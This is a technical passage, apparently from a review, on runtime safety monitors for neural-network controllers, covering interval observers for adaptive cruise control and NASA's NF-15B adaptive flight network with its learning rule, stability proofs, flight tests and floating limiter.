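Lan's published gains appear to contain a mistake. He writes L as the difference of two parts, L⁺ − L⁻, and widens the bounds for noise in proportion to their sum. His proof works only if neither part is negative, but the optimisation doesn't require this. Because it favours a small allowance for noise, it returned parts such as 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero, so the bounds make no allowance for sensor noise. Using 1 and 0 instead gives the same L and restores the proof, and with such accurate sensors it hardly widens the bounds.

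The bounds for the next step depend only on information available now, so they serve as a forecast. If the next reading falls outside its forecast range, something is wrong. Lan tested this by adding constant errors to the data that the lead car sends by radio:

| Lead car's data | Errors added | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 m | all |
| Speed | 0.09, 0.12 and 0.2 m/s | 0.12 and 0.2 m/s |
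| Acceleration | 1, 2 and −3 m/s² | none |

The observer missed these errors because it always uses a range of −3 to 2 m/s² for the lead car's acceleration and accepts any acceleration reading within it, even a false one. At 2 m/s², the car gains 0.10 m/s in one step, so the observer accepts a false speed jump of 0.09 m/s but rejects one of 0.12 m/s.

For position and speed, L equals 1, so each forecast starts from the last reading. A constant error therefore triggers an alarm only when it first appears, because the next forecast already includes it. An error that grows slowly may never trigger one. At steady speed, a position reading can exceed its forecast by about 5 mm without triggering an alarm. If a faulty sensor's error grows by 2.5 mm at every step, each reading passes, and after a minute the lead car appears 3 m further away than it is.

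Lan also used the forecast to prevent collisions. When the lower bound on the next distance is 5 m or less, the monitor raises an alert and the car brakes at 3 m/s². In his test, the alert came at about 21, 66 and 69 seconds, and the car avoided a collision. Without the alert, the car crashed, although the controller's target distance is never below 10 m. This was a single run, so we can't tell from it how often the monitor would miss a collision or raise a false alarm.

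The forecast reaches only 0.05 s ahead, so the 5 m margin provides most of the time for braking. If the lead car holds a steady speed and the brakes act at once, braking at 3 m/s² removes a closing speed v over a distance of v²/6. Five metres is enough for closing speeds up to 5.5 m/s. A car that approaches a stationary one at 20 m/s needs 67 m, so the alert would come far too late. A monitor could compare the distance with v²/6 instead of a fixed 5 m, using the worst-case values within its bounds.

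### Tighter bounds on the network

Interval arithmetic often gives a wider range than the network can produce, because it ignores how neurons' outputs depend on each other. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1.

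Lan and colleagues avoid this by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Their network uses neurons that output either their weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger, so each neuron is either on or off. The solver treats these on/off states as yes-or-no variables and finds the smallest and largest outputs the whole network can produce. For a controller with three hidden layers of ten neurons, the calculation took 0.006 s on average, well within the 0.1 s step. But in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large network that processes camera images could be too slow to check this way.

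The tighter range made a difference when the researchers added an oscillating error of up to 0.3 m/s² to the acceleration command. The command left the range from the optimisation, but stayed inside the wider one from the auxiliary networks. (A monitor with the same readings could also run a second copy of the network and compare the two commands, which would expose this fault without any range.)

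Faults in the readings were harder to catch. In one test the researchers added an oscillating error of up to 5 m to the lead car's position, and in another they added an error of up to 1 m/s to its speed. Both times the network's output changed so little that the command stayed within its range, whichever method was used to compute that range. A second copy of the network would not have exposed the faults, since it would have used the same wrong readings. Comparing the distance with its forecast range revealed both faults, so Lan and colleagues recommend checking the distance as well as the command.

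Other researchers have adapted the approach to different vehicles and faults. *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024) applies a version of Xiang's observer to a car's sideways position and calculates the gains differently. *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (Ansari Bonab, Gedefaw and Khajenejad, 2026) addresses attacks that send false data to a car. Its interval observer bounds the lead car's state while a neural network estimates the false data, so that the controller can correct for it.

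### When the guarantee fails

The mathematical guarantee is that the true state lies between the bounds at every step, provided that:

- it did so at the start;
- the car behaves as the model predicts;
- disturbances and sensor errors stay within their limits;
- the network still has the weights that the monitor used.

The guarantee covers the bounds, and the car may still be in danger. A state is certainly safe if the whole range between its bounds is safe. If the distance must exceed 5 m and the bounds are 4 and 7 m, the car may or may not be safe, and Lan and colleagues call the state's safety "undefined". An alert is the cautious response, but more of these alerts are false alarms when the bounds are wider.

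The second condition fails when the machine changes. Suppose the brakes work at half strength, as in the earlier braking example, and the network commands −3 m/s², so the car settles at −1.5 m/s². Lan's model moves the acceleration a tenth of the way towards the command at each step, so it predicts −1.65 m/s², and the next reading is 0.15 higher. With sensors accurate to 0.001 m/s², the monitor detects this discrepancy if its range for the command is narrow. A range check on the command could not detect it. If acceleration readings can be wrong by 0.1 m/s², the monitor has to allow for errors in both readings, about 0.19 m/s² in total, so it misses the fault and keeps using a model that overestimates the brakes.

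The limits on disturbances matter just as much. Lan assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than 3 m/s², but in an emergency a car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s². Its speed then falls by 0.4 m/s in one step, but the forecast allows a drop of only 0.15 m/s. The monitor would report a faulty speed sensor just when the reading was correct and urgent. Raising the limit to 8 m/s² would prevent this, but the monitor would then accept speed readings up to 0.4 m/s too low.

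### Weights that change

None of these cruise control designs covers a network that learns while driving. The auxiliary networks would be easy to update, because the monitor could copy the current weights before each step. In Lan's design, and in Xiang's when the network uses only measurements, the equations for the gains don't contain the weights. With copied weights, the bounds would correctly describe what the network was about to do, even if it had learned something dangerous. If the network is adapting to damage, the model of the car may also be wrong.

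Another option is to choose bounds that hold for a range of weights. If the first weight of the example neuron can be anywhere between 2 and 3, the sum lies between 1 and 6. These bounds hold during learning as long as the weight stays in that range, but they are wider than the bounds for a weight fixed at 2 or 3.

Engineers can also restrict the learning so that the old bounds stay true. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of weights in which the network provably keeps a required property. If an update would leave the region, their method replaces the new weights with the nearest ones inside it. For the example neuron, suppose the sum must stay between 1 and 4. The nearest permitted weights to (3, −1) are then (2, −1), the original ones, so the restriction cancels the update completely. That would be a serious drawback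 if the machine had changed and the update was the right response. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as image classification, where the property was average accuracy, and not on control. (Engineers could instead repeat the verification after a change, perhaps only for the affected states, as *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) proposes.)

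Two methods from 2026 do allow weights to change during operation, but their networks learn how the machine behaves. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Vu, Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses several linked observers, each with its own sensor and its own learned models of the unknown part of the machine's behaviour. In a simulation with five observers, learning made the bounds more than ten times narrower. Vu and colleagues prove that the errors in the weights and in the estimates stay bounded, but to guarantee that the true state stays between the lower and upper estimates, they also have to assume that the learned models always lie on either side of the machine's true behaviour. They point out that bounded weights don't imply this, and that the guarantee lapses whenever the assumption fails. The observers can't check the assumption directly because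 the true behaviour is unknown.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) gives a probabilistic safety guarantee instead. A network learns the difference between the model and the real machine, and conformal prediction, the statistical method that Chakraborty and colleagues used for taxiing, gives a range around the network's estimate. The method keeps recalculating the range from recent data, weighting some observations more than others. The controller allows for every value in the range, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

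## The F-15's move from a frozen to an adaptive network

NASA's research aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with the tail number 837. It had small extra surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. There was no mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, so software controlled every movement of the surfaces. In 1999 this software included a frozen network. In 2003 it included a network that learned but had no influence on the flight, and in 2006 it included one that learned and altered the commands to the control surfaces. Engineers could compare the frozen network's outputs with a table of expected values, but they could not make such a table for the 2006 network because the right output depended on damage that had not yet happened.

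### A frozen network with a training error

An aerodynamic derivative describes how strongly one quantity affects another, such as how much the moment that pitches the nose up or down changes with each degree of angle of attack. The F-15's research controller needed 26 derivatives, which vary with the flight condition. *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes the neural network that supplied them. Engineers trained the network on the ground with wind-tunnel data, and the controller used the network's outputs to update a model of the aircraft.

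According to Tech Briefs, the network sent its outputs only to instruments on the first flights, and to the controller on later ones. The pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional controls. By the end of the flights in April 1999, pilots were satisfied with the roll response, but the aircraft followed pitch commands less closely.

*Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) attributes this to training data that described the aircraft with square engine nozzles, although it now had round ones. Nobody noticed the mistake until after the 1999 flights. When NASA revived the programme in 2001, the team deliberately left it in to see whether a learning network could detect it. The frozen network flew again in 2002.

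Tech Briefs, Hageman and colleagues, and Williams-Hayes mention no automatic check on the network's outputs in 1999 or 2002. Williams-Hayes describes one for the 2003 system. This check scaled each derivative to between 0 and 1, combined groups of derivatives into checksums, and compared the checksums with values in a table. It disengaged the research system if the error exceeded a threshold even once, or if it exceeded a persistence threshold for a set number of cycles.

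Williams-Hayes does not give the formula for the checksum. If it is a plain sum, errors can cancel. For example, the sum stays the same if one derivative is 0.2 too high and another is 0.2 too low. The table would also miss the nozzle mistake if its values came from the same wind-tunnel data, because the network reproduced those data accurately.

### Learning without authority

For the 2003 flights, NASA added software that estimated derivatives from the last 10 seconds of flight by comparing the movements of the control surfaces with the aircraft's response. It estimated only 13 of the 26 derivatives, because some surfaces move together and their effects are hard to separate. A learning network called a dynamic cell structure stored the differences between these estimates and the frozen network's values. It could retrieve a correction when the aircraft returned to a similar flight condition.

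The learning network accepted an estimate only if its standard and relative errors were small, the aircraft was moving enough to reveal the derivative, and the estimate had passed the standard-error test for several cycles. In a simulated smooth deceleration, the estimates became erratic and failed the tests. In flight data from early 2003, Hageman and colleagues found that no estimate passed during one period of rapidly changing speed. The tests kept bad data out of the network but could stop it from learning when conditions changed quickly.

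In the summer of 2003, the aircraft recorded the network's corrections and sent them to the ground, but not to the controller. During an automatic 15-second manoeuvre, the first valid estimate arrived after about 4 seconds. For the derivative most relevant to the nozzle mistake, the correction was 0.0025 in one manoeuvre and 0.0024 in another, more than half the frozen network's value. The corrections to another derivative were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections into a simulation, the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best level on the standard scale.

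Hageman and colleagues also let the learning network update the controller, but only in simulation. When they introduced an error in one derivative, the simulated aircraft followed pitch commands poorly. After they switched learning on and the pilot made one short set of pitch, roll and yaw inputs, the aircraft followed pitch commands closely.

### From derivatives to commands

The network that NASA flew with authority over the controls in early 2006 corrected errors instead of estimating derivatives. Its controller starts from a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond to the stick. A simplified model of the aircraft converts the desired response into movements of the control surfaces, and conventional feedback corrects the remaining error. The network adds a correction when errors are too large for this feedback (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results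 from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). The simplified model initially used constant derivatives for a single flight condition, so the rest of the controller had to make up for its inaccuracies (Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues, *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*).

The network was a sigma-pi network, which adds up weighted products of its inputs. The flight version left out the products, so each output was a weighted sum of the inputs. Separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw had 7, 6 and 10 weights. The pitch network's inputs were the pitch, roll and yaw commands, the pitch error, the accumulated pitch error, the angle of attack, and a constant 1.

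Engineers can check a derivative in a wind tunnel, but the right value for the weight that feeds roll commands into pitch depends on what has broken on the aircraft. The network also ran on a single research computer. NASA therefore put separate monitors, including a floating limiter on the network's commands, in the redundant flight computers.

### The learning rule

Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the network's equations. With e for the difference between the desired and the measured response, and a prime for a rate of change, they are:

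Z = K₁ × (accumulated e) + K₂ × e + K₃ × e′

W′ = −G(Z·B + L|Z|W)

output = WᵀB

- Z is the learning signal, which combines the accumulated error, the present error and its rate of change. The gains K₁, K₂ and K₃ set their importance.
- B is the list of inputs, and W is the list of weights. WᵀB is the weighted sum of the inputs.
- G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the weights change.
- L sets the strength of a leak that pulls every weight towards zero. Because of the factor |Z|, the leak stops when the learning signal is zero, so the network does not forget what it has learned while the aircraft is flying well.

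Suppose, using invented figures, that Z = 0.5, G = 0.2, L = 0.1, and one input is the constant 1. If the weight on that input starts at 0, it initially changes at −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 per second. The controller must subtract the network's output from the command, so that a falling weight raises the command and reduces the error. If Z stays positive, the weight keeps falling until it reaches −10, where the leak cancels the learning term. In general, a weight that starts within ±b/L, where b is the largest size of its input, always stays in that range.

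This limit does not depend on the aircraft, but it is useful only if b is known in advance. The constant input always equals 1, but the accumulated error has no obvious maximum. NASA added fixed limits on the weights for the flight tests.

### What the stability proof guarantees

Larson and colleagues state that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounded tracking errors and weights, but they do not show the proof. One input b and one weight w are enough to work through the main idea. The leak here has a constant strength σ instead of L|Z| to keep the algebra short.

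Let the aircraft have an unexpected acceleration w*b, which the controller tries to cancel by subtracting wb. The ideal weight is therefore w*, and the weight error is w̃ = w − w*. Everything that the weight cannot cancel, such as gusts, goes into a disturbance d. Conventional feedback of strength k reduces the error e, and γ is the adaptation gain. The equations are:

e′ = −ke + bw̃ + d

w′ = −γ(be + σw)

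A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that a system settles down. Here it is V = e²/2 + w̃²/2γ, which is zero only when both errors are zero. As long as w* is constant, w̃ changes at the same rate as w, so

V′ = ee′ + w̃w′/γ = −ke² + bw̃e + de − bw̃e − σw̃w

The two terms with bw̃e cancel. This is the purpose of the learning rule, and it works even though nobody knows w̃. Replacing w with w̃ + w* gives

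V′ = −ke² + de − σw̃² − σw̃w*

The signs of de and −σw̃w* are unknown, but their size is limited. For any two numbers, the product is at most half the sum of their squares, so de ≤ ke²/2 + d²/2k, and −σw̃w* ≤ σw̃²/2 + σw*²/2. Therefore

V′ ≤ −ke²/2 − σw̃²/2 + d²/2k + σw*²/2

Only the negative terms grow with the errors, so V must fall whenever the errors are large enough. The errors eventually shrink to a certain size, the ultimate bound, and stay within it or arbitrarily close to it. Without the leak (σ = 0), no term would limit w̃, so a persistent disturbance could make the weight drift indefinitely.

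Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, write that the ultimate bounds and the time needed to reach them "can't be explicitly calculated from the theory". In the one-weight case, they can. Let D be the largest possible disturbance, C = D²/2k + σw*²/2, and α the smaller of k and σγ. Then V′ ≤ −αV + C, which gives

V(t) ≤ C/α + (V(0) − C/α) × e^(−αt)

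In the last factor, e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error. The ultimate bound on the error is √(2C/α). With k = 2, γ = 10, σ = 0.1, D = 0.2 and w* = 1, C is 0.06 and the bound is 0.35. If the error starts at 2 and the weight at 0, the formula guarantees an error below 0.5 after 3.4 seconds.

If damage changes w* to 3, the bound rises to 0.96, and the formula no longer guarantees that the error will ever fall below 0.5. But the bound is higher than necessary, because with b = 1 and a constant disturbance of at most 0.2, the error settles at 0.27 or less.

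Jacklin and colleagues are therefore wrong about the theory in this simple case, but right about its use for unforeseen damage. The calculation needs limits on w* and D, which engineers can only assume before the fault occurs. A fault can also change k, since damage that halves the effect of the controls also halves the effect of the feedback. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the error exceeded 0.35, but after the damage in this example, an error of 0.9 would still be consistent with the proof.

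*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) makes two further criticisms. One is that Lyapunov proofs require a known model of the aircraft, so they cannot establish stability once damage changes the model. This criticism is too strong for the one-weight case, because the proof never uses the value of w*. After a sudden change, V starts from a new value and the same argument applies, provided that an ideal weight still exists, the remaining disturbance is bounded, and the controls still push in the right direction.

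Jacklin's other criticism is that the proofs do not guarantee how fast the network learns, and the one-weight case supports it. The ultimate bound on the weight error is √(2γC/α), which is at least |w*| for any gains the designer chooses. A network that learns nothing and stays at w = 0 has a weight error of exactly |w*|. The proof therefore limits the error in flight but does not guarantee that the network gets closer to the right weight.

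Deep networks, which have several layers of weights, make the cancellation harder. With two layers of one weight each, the output is w₁w₂b, and it differs from the ideal output by (w₁w̃₂ + w₂w̃₁ − w̃₁w̃₂)b. The learning rule can cancel the first two terms because w₁ and w₂ are known, but the third contains the product of the unknown errors w̃₁ and w̃₂. The proof must treat this term as a disturbance, which can be large when the weights are far from ideal. Designers then need to limit the weights or start them close enough to their ideal values. The F-15's network avoided this problem because its output was a plain weighted sum.

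### Learning too fast, too little or for too long

A higher adaptation gain lets the network respond sooner, but Jacklin warns that it often causes rapid oscillation in the tracking error, especially when the measurements are noisy. The one-weight case shows how this happens. With b = 1 and no leak or disturbance, the two equations combine into

e″ + ke′ + γe = 0

which also describes a weight on a spring, with γ as the stiffness and k as the friction. For k = 2, the error does not oscillate if γ is 1, but if γ is 100 it oscillates about 1.6 times a second and dies away slowly. The proof permits this, because V can keep falling while the error swings back and forth.

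A delay in the network's correction can make the system unstable. With γ = 10 the system stays stable if the delay is below 0.21 seconds, but with γ = 100 the limit is only 0.02 seconds. The F-15's weights changed every 0.0125 seconds, so at the higher gain a delay of two updates would be too long. Jacklin notes that engineers usually need detailed simulation to find a gain that lets the network adapt fast enough without causing oscillation.

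Learning can also stall. The weights change only while there is an error, so they stop changing once the aircraft flies well, even if they are wrong. Suppose a network has two inputs, both equal to 1 in level flight, and the ideal weights are 1 and 0. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output, so there is no error to correct and the weights stay the same. If a turn raises the second input to 3, the output becomes 2 instead of 1. The wrong weights are a latent fault until the turn begins, and a monitor that checks for steady weights and small errors would not detect it before then.

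The usual remedy is excitation, which means moving the aircraft enough to separate the effects of the inputs. Jacklin points out that a deliberate test signal improves learning but makes steady flight less accurate. Without one, the network may start to learn from sensor noise. Engineers can switch learning off when errors are small, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very difficult to verify by analysis.

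On the F-15, the network ignored errors inside a dead zone. Engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they observed. Larson and colleagues report ground simulator tests in which a pilot flew an undamaged aircraft at high and low dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with speed). Four of the yaw weights still kept growing throughout each test, and the yaw command grew with them.

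The weights stayed far below 1. When the pilot disengaged the network, the sideways acceleration changed by at most 0.08 g, well within the pilots' limit of 0.5 g, and the team accepted the result. But the aircraft had no fault, so the weights were not growing in response to damage. A short test cannot show whether such growth will level off, or how large the jolt would be if the network were disengaged much later.

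### Flying with a jammed tail surface

The F-15's stabilators, the movable horizontal tail surfaces on either side, provide most of its pitch and roll control. To simulate a jam, the flight computer held the left stabilator at its position for steady flight (trim), or 2° or 4° away from it. A pitch command then produced only half the usual pitching moment and caused more roll than pitch.

Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10. Without a jam, both gave a 2 for fine tracking. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for the same task with the jam:

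| Position of jam | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The pilots adapted too. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 on a later flight, and the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to offset the unwanted roll. Their adaptation left less for the network to improve. The diagonal movements also made the pitch and roll signals rise and fall together, as in the example of the two inputs, and this may have affected the weights.

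With the network on and the jam 2° from trim, pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish. The unwanted roll from a pitch command fell by about 30 per cent near the frequency that mattered most. In both cases rated 7, however, pilot B encountered a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response keep each other going.

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was the weight that fed roll commands into pitch, which had reached 0.33. Setting it to 0 restored the normal roll response but brought back more of the unwanted pitching. Leaving it at 0.33 and changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 also fixed the problem.

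A separate range check on each weight would have missed this problem because all the weights were within their limits. The weight of 0.33 was harmful only in combination with the weight of −0.15 in the roll network. With the jam 4° from trim, a larger weight in the roll network offset the effect, and pilot B had no oscillation.

The network did not correct the roll weight because the errors during the oscillation fell inside the dead zone. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to ordinary manoeuvres. In pitch, one weight reached its lower limit of −0.5, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a wider limit might have allowed better control.

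### Flying with reduced stability

For the second simulated failure, NASA changed how the canards responded to the angle of attack. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how much stability remained. The table gives his gain margins, the percentage by which the pitch control loop's response could weaken before the aircraft became unstable, and his phase margins, the extra lag the loop could tolerate. A more negative canard setting means a more severe failure.

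| Canard setting | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

This is stronger evidence for adaptation than the formation flights, because the margins come from measurements and the benefit grew with the severity of the failure. But a stability margin strictly applies only to a controller that does not change. Bosworth calculated the margins as if the weights had stayed at their average values during each measurement, so each margin describes the network at one stage of its learning.

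The weights kept changing afterwards, particularly with the more severe failures. At a setting of −1.5, the pilot repeated a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed. Nobody expected the aircraft to follow the fastest movements, and it could not, but the network treated the difference as an error to correct. One weight reached its limit. After the second sweep, the aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the control loop's response had become stronger, leaving less margin before it became too strong. Signs of a resonance appeared at about 15 radians per second, and Bosworth warns that further increases could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate.

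The learning rule could not prevent this, because it used the tracking error and had no measurement of the stability margin. It would react only once the margin was so small that the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth suggests including the margin in the learning rule, or making the reference model less demanding for a damaged aircraft.

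## The F-15's fixed flight limits and floating limiter

A single fault in the research computer that ran the learning network could send a wrong command to the control surfaces. Larson and colleagues considered the likely worst case to be a hardover, a sudden, sustained command that drives a control surface towards its limit. The redundant flight computers had to catch such a command, disengage the network and return control to the conventional controller. The pilots also required that disengagement change the acceleration from steady flight by no more than 2 g in the aircraft's up-and-down direction (normal acceleration) and no more than 0.5 g sideways.

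NASA first used fixed limits on the aircraft's motion. In simulation, these triggered too late in a pitch hardover and did not trigger at all in a roll hardover. The team then added a floating limiter to monitor the network's commands. Its upper and lower limits follow each command, but no faster than a set rate.

### Fixed limits on the aircraft's motion

The pilot selected one of two sets of flight limits on a cockpit display:

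| Quantity | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Pitch rate | ±45 deg/s | ±60 deg/s |
| Roll rate | ±75 deg/s | ±300 deg/s |
| Yaw rate | ±15 deg/s | ±60 deg/s |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |

Both sets also restricted the angle of attack to between −4° and 12°, the speed to between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, and the altitude to between 15,000 and 35,000 ft. If any quantity left its range, the flight computers switched back to the conventional controller.

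Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the acceleration went on rising to about 10.5 g. (The wide set allows only 5 g, so either the simulation used a different setting or the monitor responded 1 g late.)

The delay occurs because the wing produces more lift only after the command has moved the tail surfaces, the tail has rotated the aircraft, and the rotation has increased the angle of attack. When the accelerometer reads 6 g, the nose is already rising fast. Disengagement removes the command, but the aircraft keeps rotating and the lift keeps growing until the tail has moved back and stopped the rotation.

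A lower limit would trigger sooner, but it would also rule out maneuvers the tests required. Pilots had to track a target in a 3 g turn and fly wind-up turns, which tighten steadily, to 4 g. An accelerometer reading of 3 g could come from a turn the pilot wanted or from the early part of a hardover, so a fixed limit on acceleration cannot distinguish the two.

In the simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did nothing. Rolling turns the aircraft about its long axis and needn't push it hard sideways. The limit on roll rate also gives little protection, since the wide set allows 300 deg/s, fast enough for a full roll in 1.2 seconds. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

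With the floating limiter, the peak was about 2.3 g. If that figure includes the 1 g of level flight, the hardover changed the acceleration by 1.3 g, which is within the pilots' limit. The floating limiter did better because it acts before the control surfaces have moved far.

### Limits based on a signal's recent behaviour

The floating limiter grew out of a more elaborate design from West Virginia University. In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) describe a monitor for an aircraft with three modes. In nominal mode, the conventional controller flies the aircraft. In research mode, the experimental controller and its network take over. In failure mode, which the pilot can enter only from research mode, the flight computer also simulates a damaged control surface. In *Design of safety monitor schemes for a fault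 tolerant flight control system*, Perhinschi, Napolitano and colleagues (2006) likewise say the scheme is meant to make these mode changes safe.

The monitor's checks fall into nine categories:

1. failures elsewhere in the aircraft, such as in the engines or sensors
2. faults reported by the research computer
3. flight outside the permitted speeds and altitudes
4. accelerations, rotation rates or airflow angles beyond fixed limits
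5. an unsuitable configuration, such as low fuel
6. failures of the data link between the computers
7. poor tracking of the commanded rotation rates
8. excessive movement of the control surfaces
9. excessive activity in the network

Categories 1 to 6 produce only a green or a red flag. Categories 7 to 9 can also produce a yellow one, because they have two sets of limits, which the monitor calculates from the signal itself:

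caution limits = mean ± (b₁ × standard deviation + bias)

failure limits = mean ± (b₂ × standard deviation + bias)

Filters estimate the signal's mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it has been varying. In an invented example, a control surface has averaged 2° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, and the designer has chosen b₁ = 2, b₂ = 4 and a bias of 1°. The caution limits are then 0° and 4°, and the failure limits are −1° and 5°. Without the bias, the limits would narrow around a signal that had been steady for a while, and the next small movement would raise a flag.

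A red flag returns the aircraft to the conventional controller. A yellow flag in failure mode removes the simulated damage but leaves the network engaged, and in research mode it stops the pilot from simulating damage. To avoid false alarms from noise, the monitor raises a flag only when the signal has exceeded its limits a set number of times within a set period. Napolitano and colleagues also widened the limits briefly after each simulated failure, because the control surface positions and the network's outputs then have to change more than usual.

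These limits work less well when a signal deteriorates gradually. A slowly growing oscillation also raises the standard deviation, which widens the limits that should catch it.

In one simulation, the pilot made deliberately demanding inputs. The pilot engaged research mode at 15, 30 and 50 seconds, and each time the control surfaces moved too much and the monitor switched back to nominal mode. At 60 seconds the network was on again, and at 70 seconds a simulated failure locked the right stabilator at −4°. Five seconds later a yellow flag removed the failure, and a red flag soon returned the aircraft to the conventional controller. Napolitano and colleagues write that the scheme performed as expected. But nothing had failed before the first three interventions, so although the simulation shows that the monitor reacts to vigorous control movements, it doesn't show that the monitor can distinguish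 them from a fault.

### From 36 signals to six

Napolitano and colleagues then looked for the most useful signals in categories 7 and 9. They considered 36 signals, 12 each for roll, pitch and yaw. Six of the 12 describe tracking: the tracking error, its mean, its standard deviation, and the rate of change of each. The other six describe the network: its output, the sum of its weights, the sum of the updates to its weights, and the rate of change of each.

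In many simulations, the researchers found none of these redundant, because any of them could be the first to reveal a problem. They illustrate this with two failures of control surfaces:

| Failure | Check on the network's output | Check on the sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | raised a red flag | stayed within limits |
| Case 2 | stayed within limits | raised a red flag |

The two checks can disagree because the output depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Weights can grow a lot with little effect on the output if the inputs they multiply are near zero. A large input can produce a large output even when the weights have barely changed. A sum can also stay the same while individual weights change, since one may rise by as much as another falls.

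Despite this result, the team kept only the tracking error and the network's output for each of the three axes, six signals in all, because NASA wanted a simpler monitor that engineers could validate more easily. Napolitano and colleagues argue that abnormal situations will show up in these signals, and that tighter limits can make up for the slower detection, though they will also cause more false alarms. This is reasonable for faults that disturb the aircraft, because these eventually affect the tracking error, but weaker for a fault like case 2, which the output check missed. Only the tracking error could then reveal the fault, and a network whose weights have gone wrong may still track well until the pilot starts a different manoeuvre.

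Both cases were also failures of control surfaces, not of the network. The network was there to compensate for such failures, so a red flag would have disconnected it when it was needed.

The same problem appeared when the team tested the six-signal version. In a 20-second simulation, the right stabilator locked 4° from trim at 7 seconds and was released at 15 seconds. The monitor flagged the roll tracking error soon after the surface locked and again just after its release. The network's roll output crossed its upper limit at 15.275 seconds, and the flag followed at 15.4 seconds. The network was reacting to the aircraft's recovery, and the monitor flagged that reaction as a fault. Napolitano and colleagues had chosen the settings only to demonstrate the monitor, so the simulation doesn't show how often a properly tuned monitor would make this mistake.

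### How the floating limiter works

The simplified monitor no longer uses averages and standard deviations. For each signal, it updates an upper and a lower limit at every time step:

upper(n) = min[ s(n) + Δ, upper(n−1) + R × dt ]

lower(n) = max[ s(n) − Δ, lower(n−1) − R × dt ]

- s(n) is the signal at step n, after limiting.
- Δ is how far the signal can move at any speed before it meets a limit.
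- R is the drift rate, the fastest speed at which a limit can move outwards.
- dt is the length of the time step.

Napolitano and colleagues print the previous *upper* limit in the second equation, which must be a misprint. As printed, the equation would put the lower limit just beneath the upper one, and a steady signal in the middle would immediately violate it. The signal in the equations also has to be the limited one, because a large jump in the unlimited signal would raise the lower limit above the upper limit.

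In the following invented example, Δ is 10, the limits can drift by 2 per step, and the persistence counter has a limit of 3. The command rises gently and then jumps to 30.

| Step | Command requested | Upper limit | Command passed on | Persistence counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
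| 5 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 3: disengage |

The limiter clamps the command as soon as it reaches the limit, but disengages the network only when the counter reaches its threshold. If the command had fallen back to 4 at step 4, the counter would have returned to zero and the network would have stayed in control. The aircraft would then have received only a brief command of 16 instead of the jump to 30.

A command that rises by 2 at every step never reaches the moving upper limit, however large it gets. Napolitano and colleagues therefore added a range limit, a fixed maximum and minimum that the moving limits cannot pass. In the version that NASA flew, crossing the range limit disengages the network immediately (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*).

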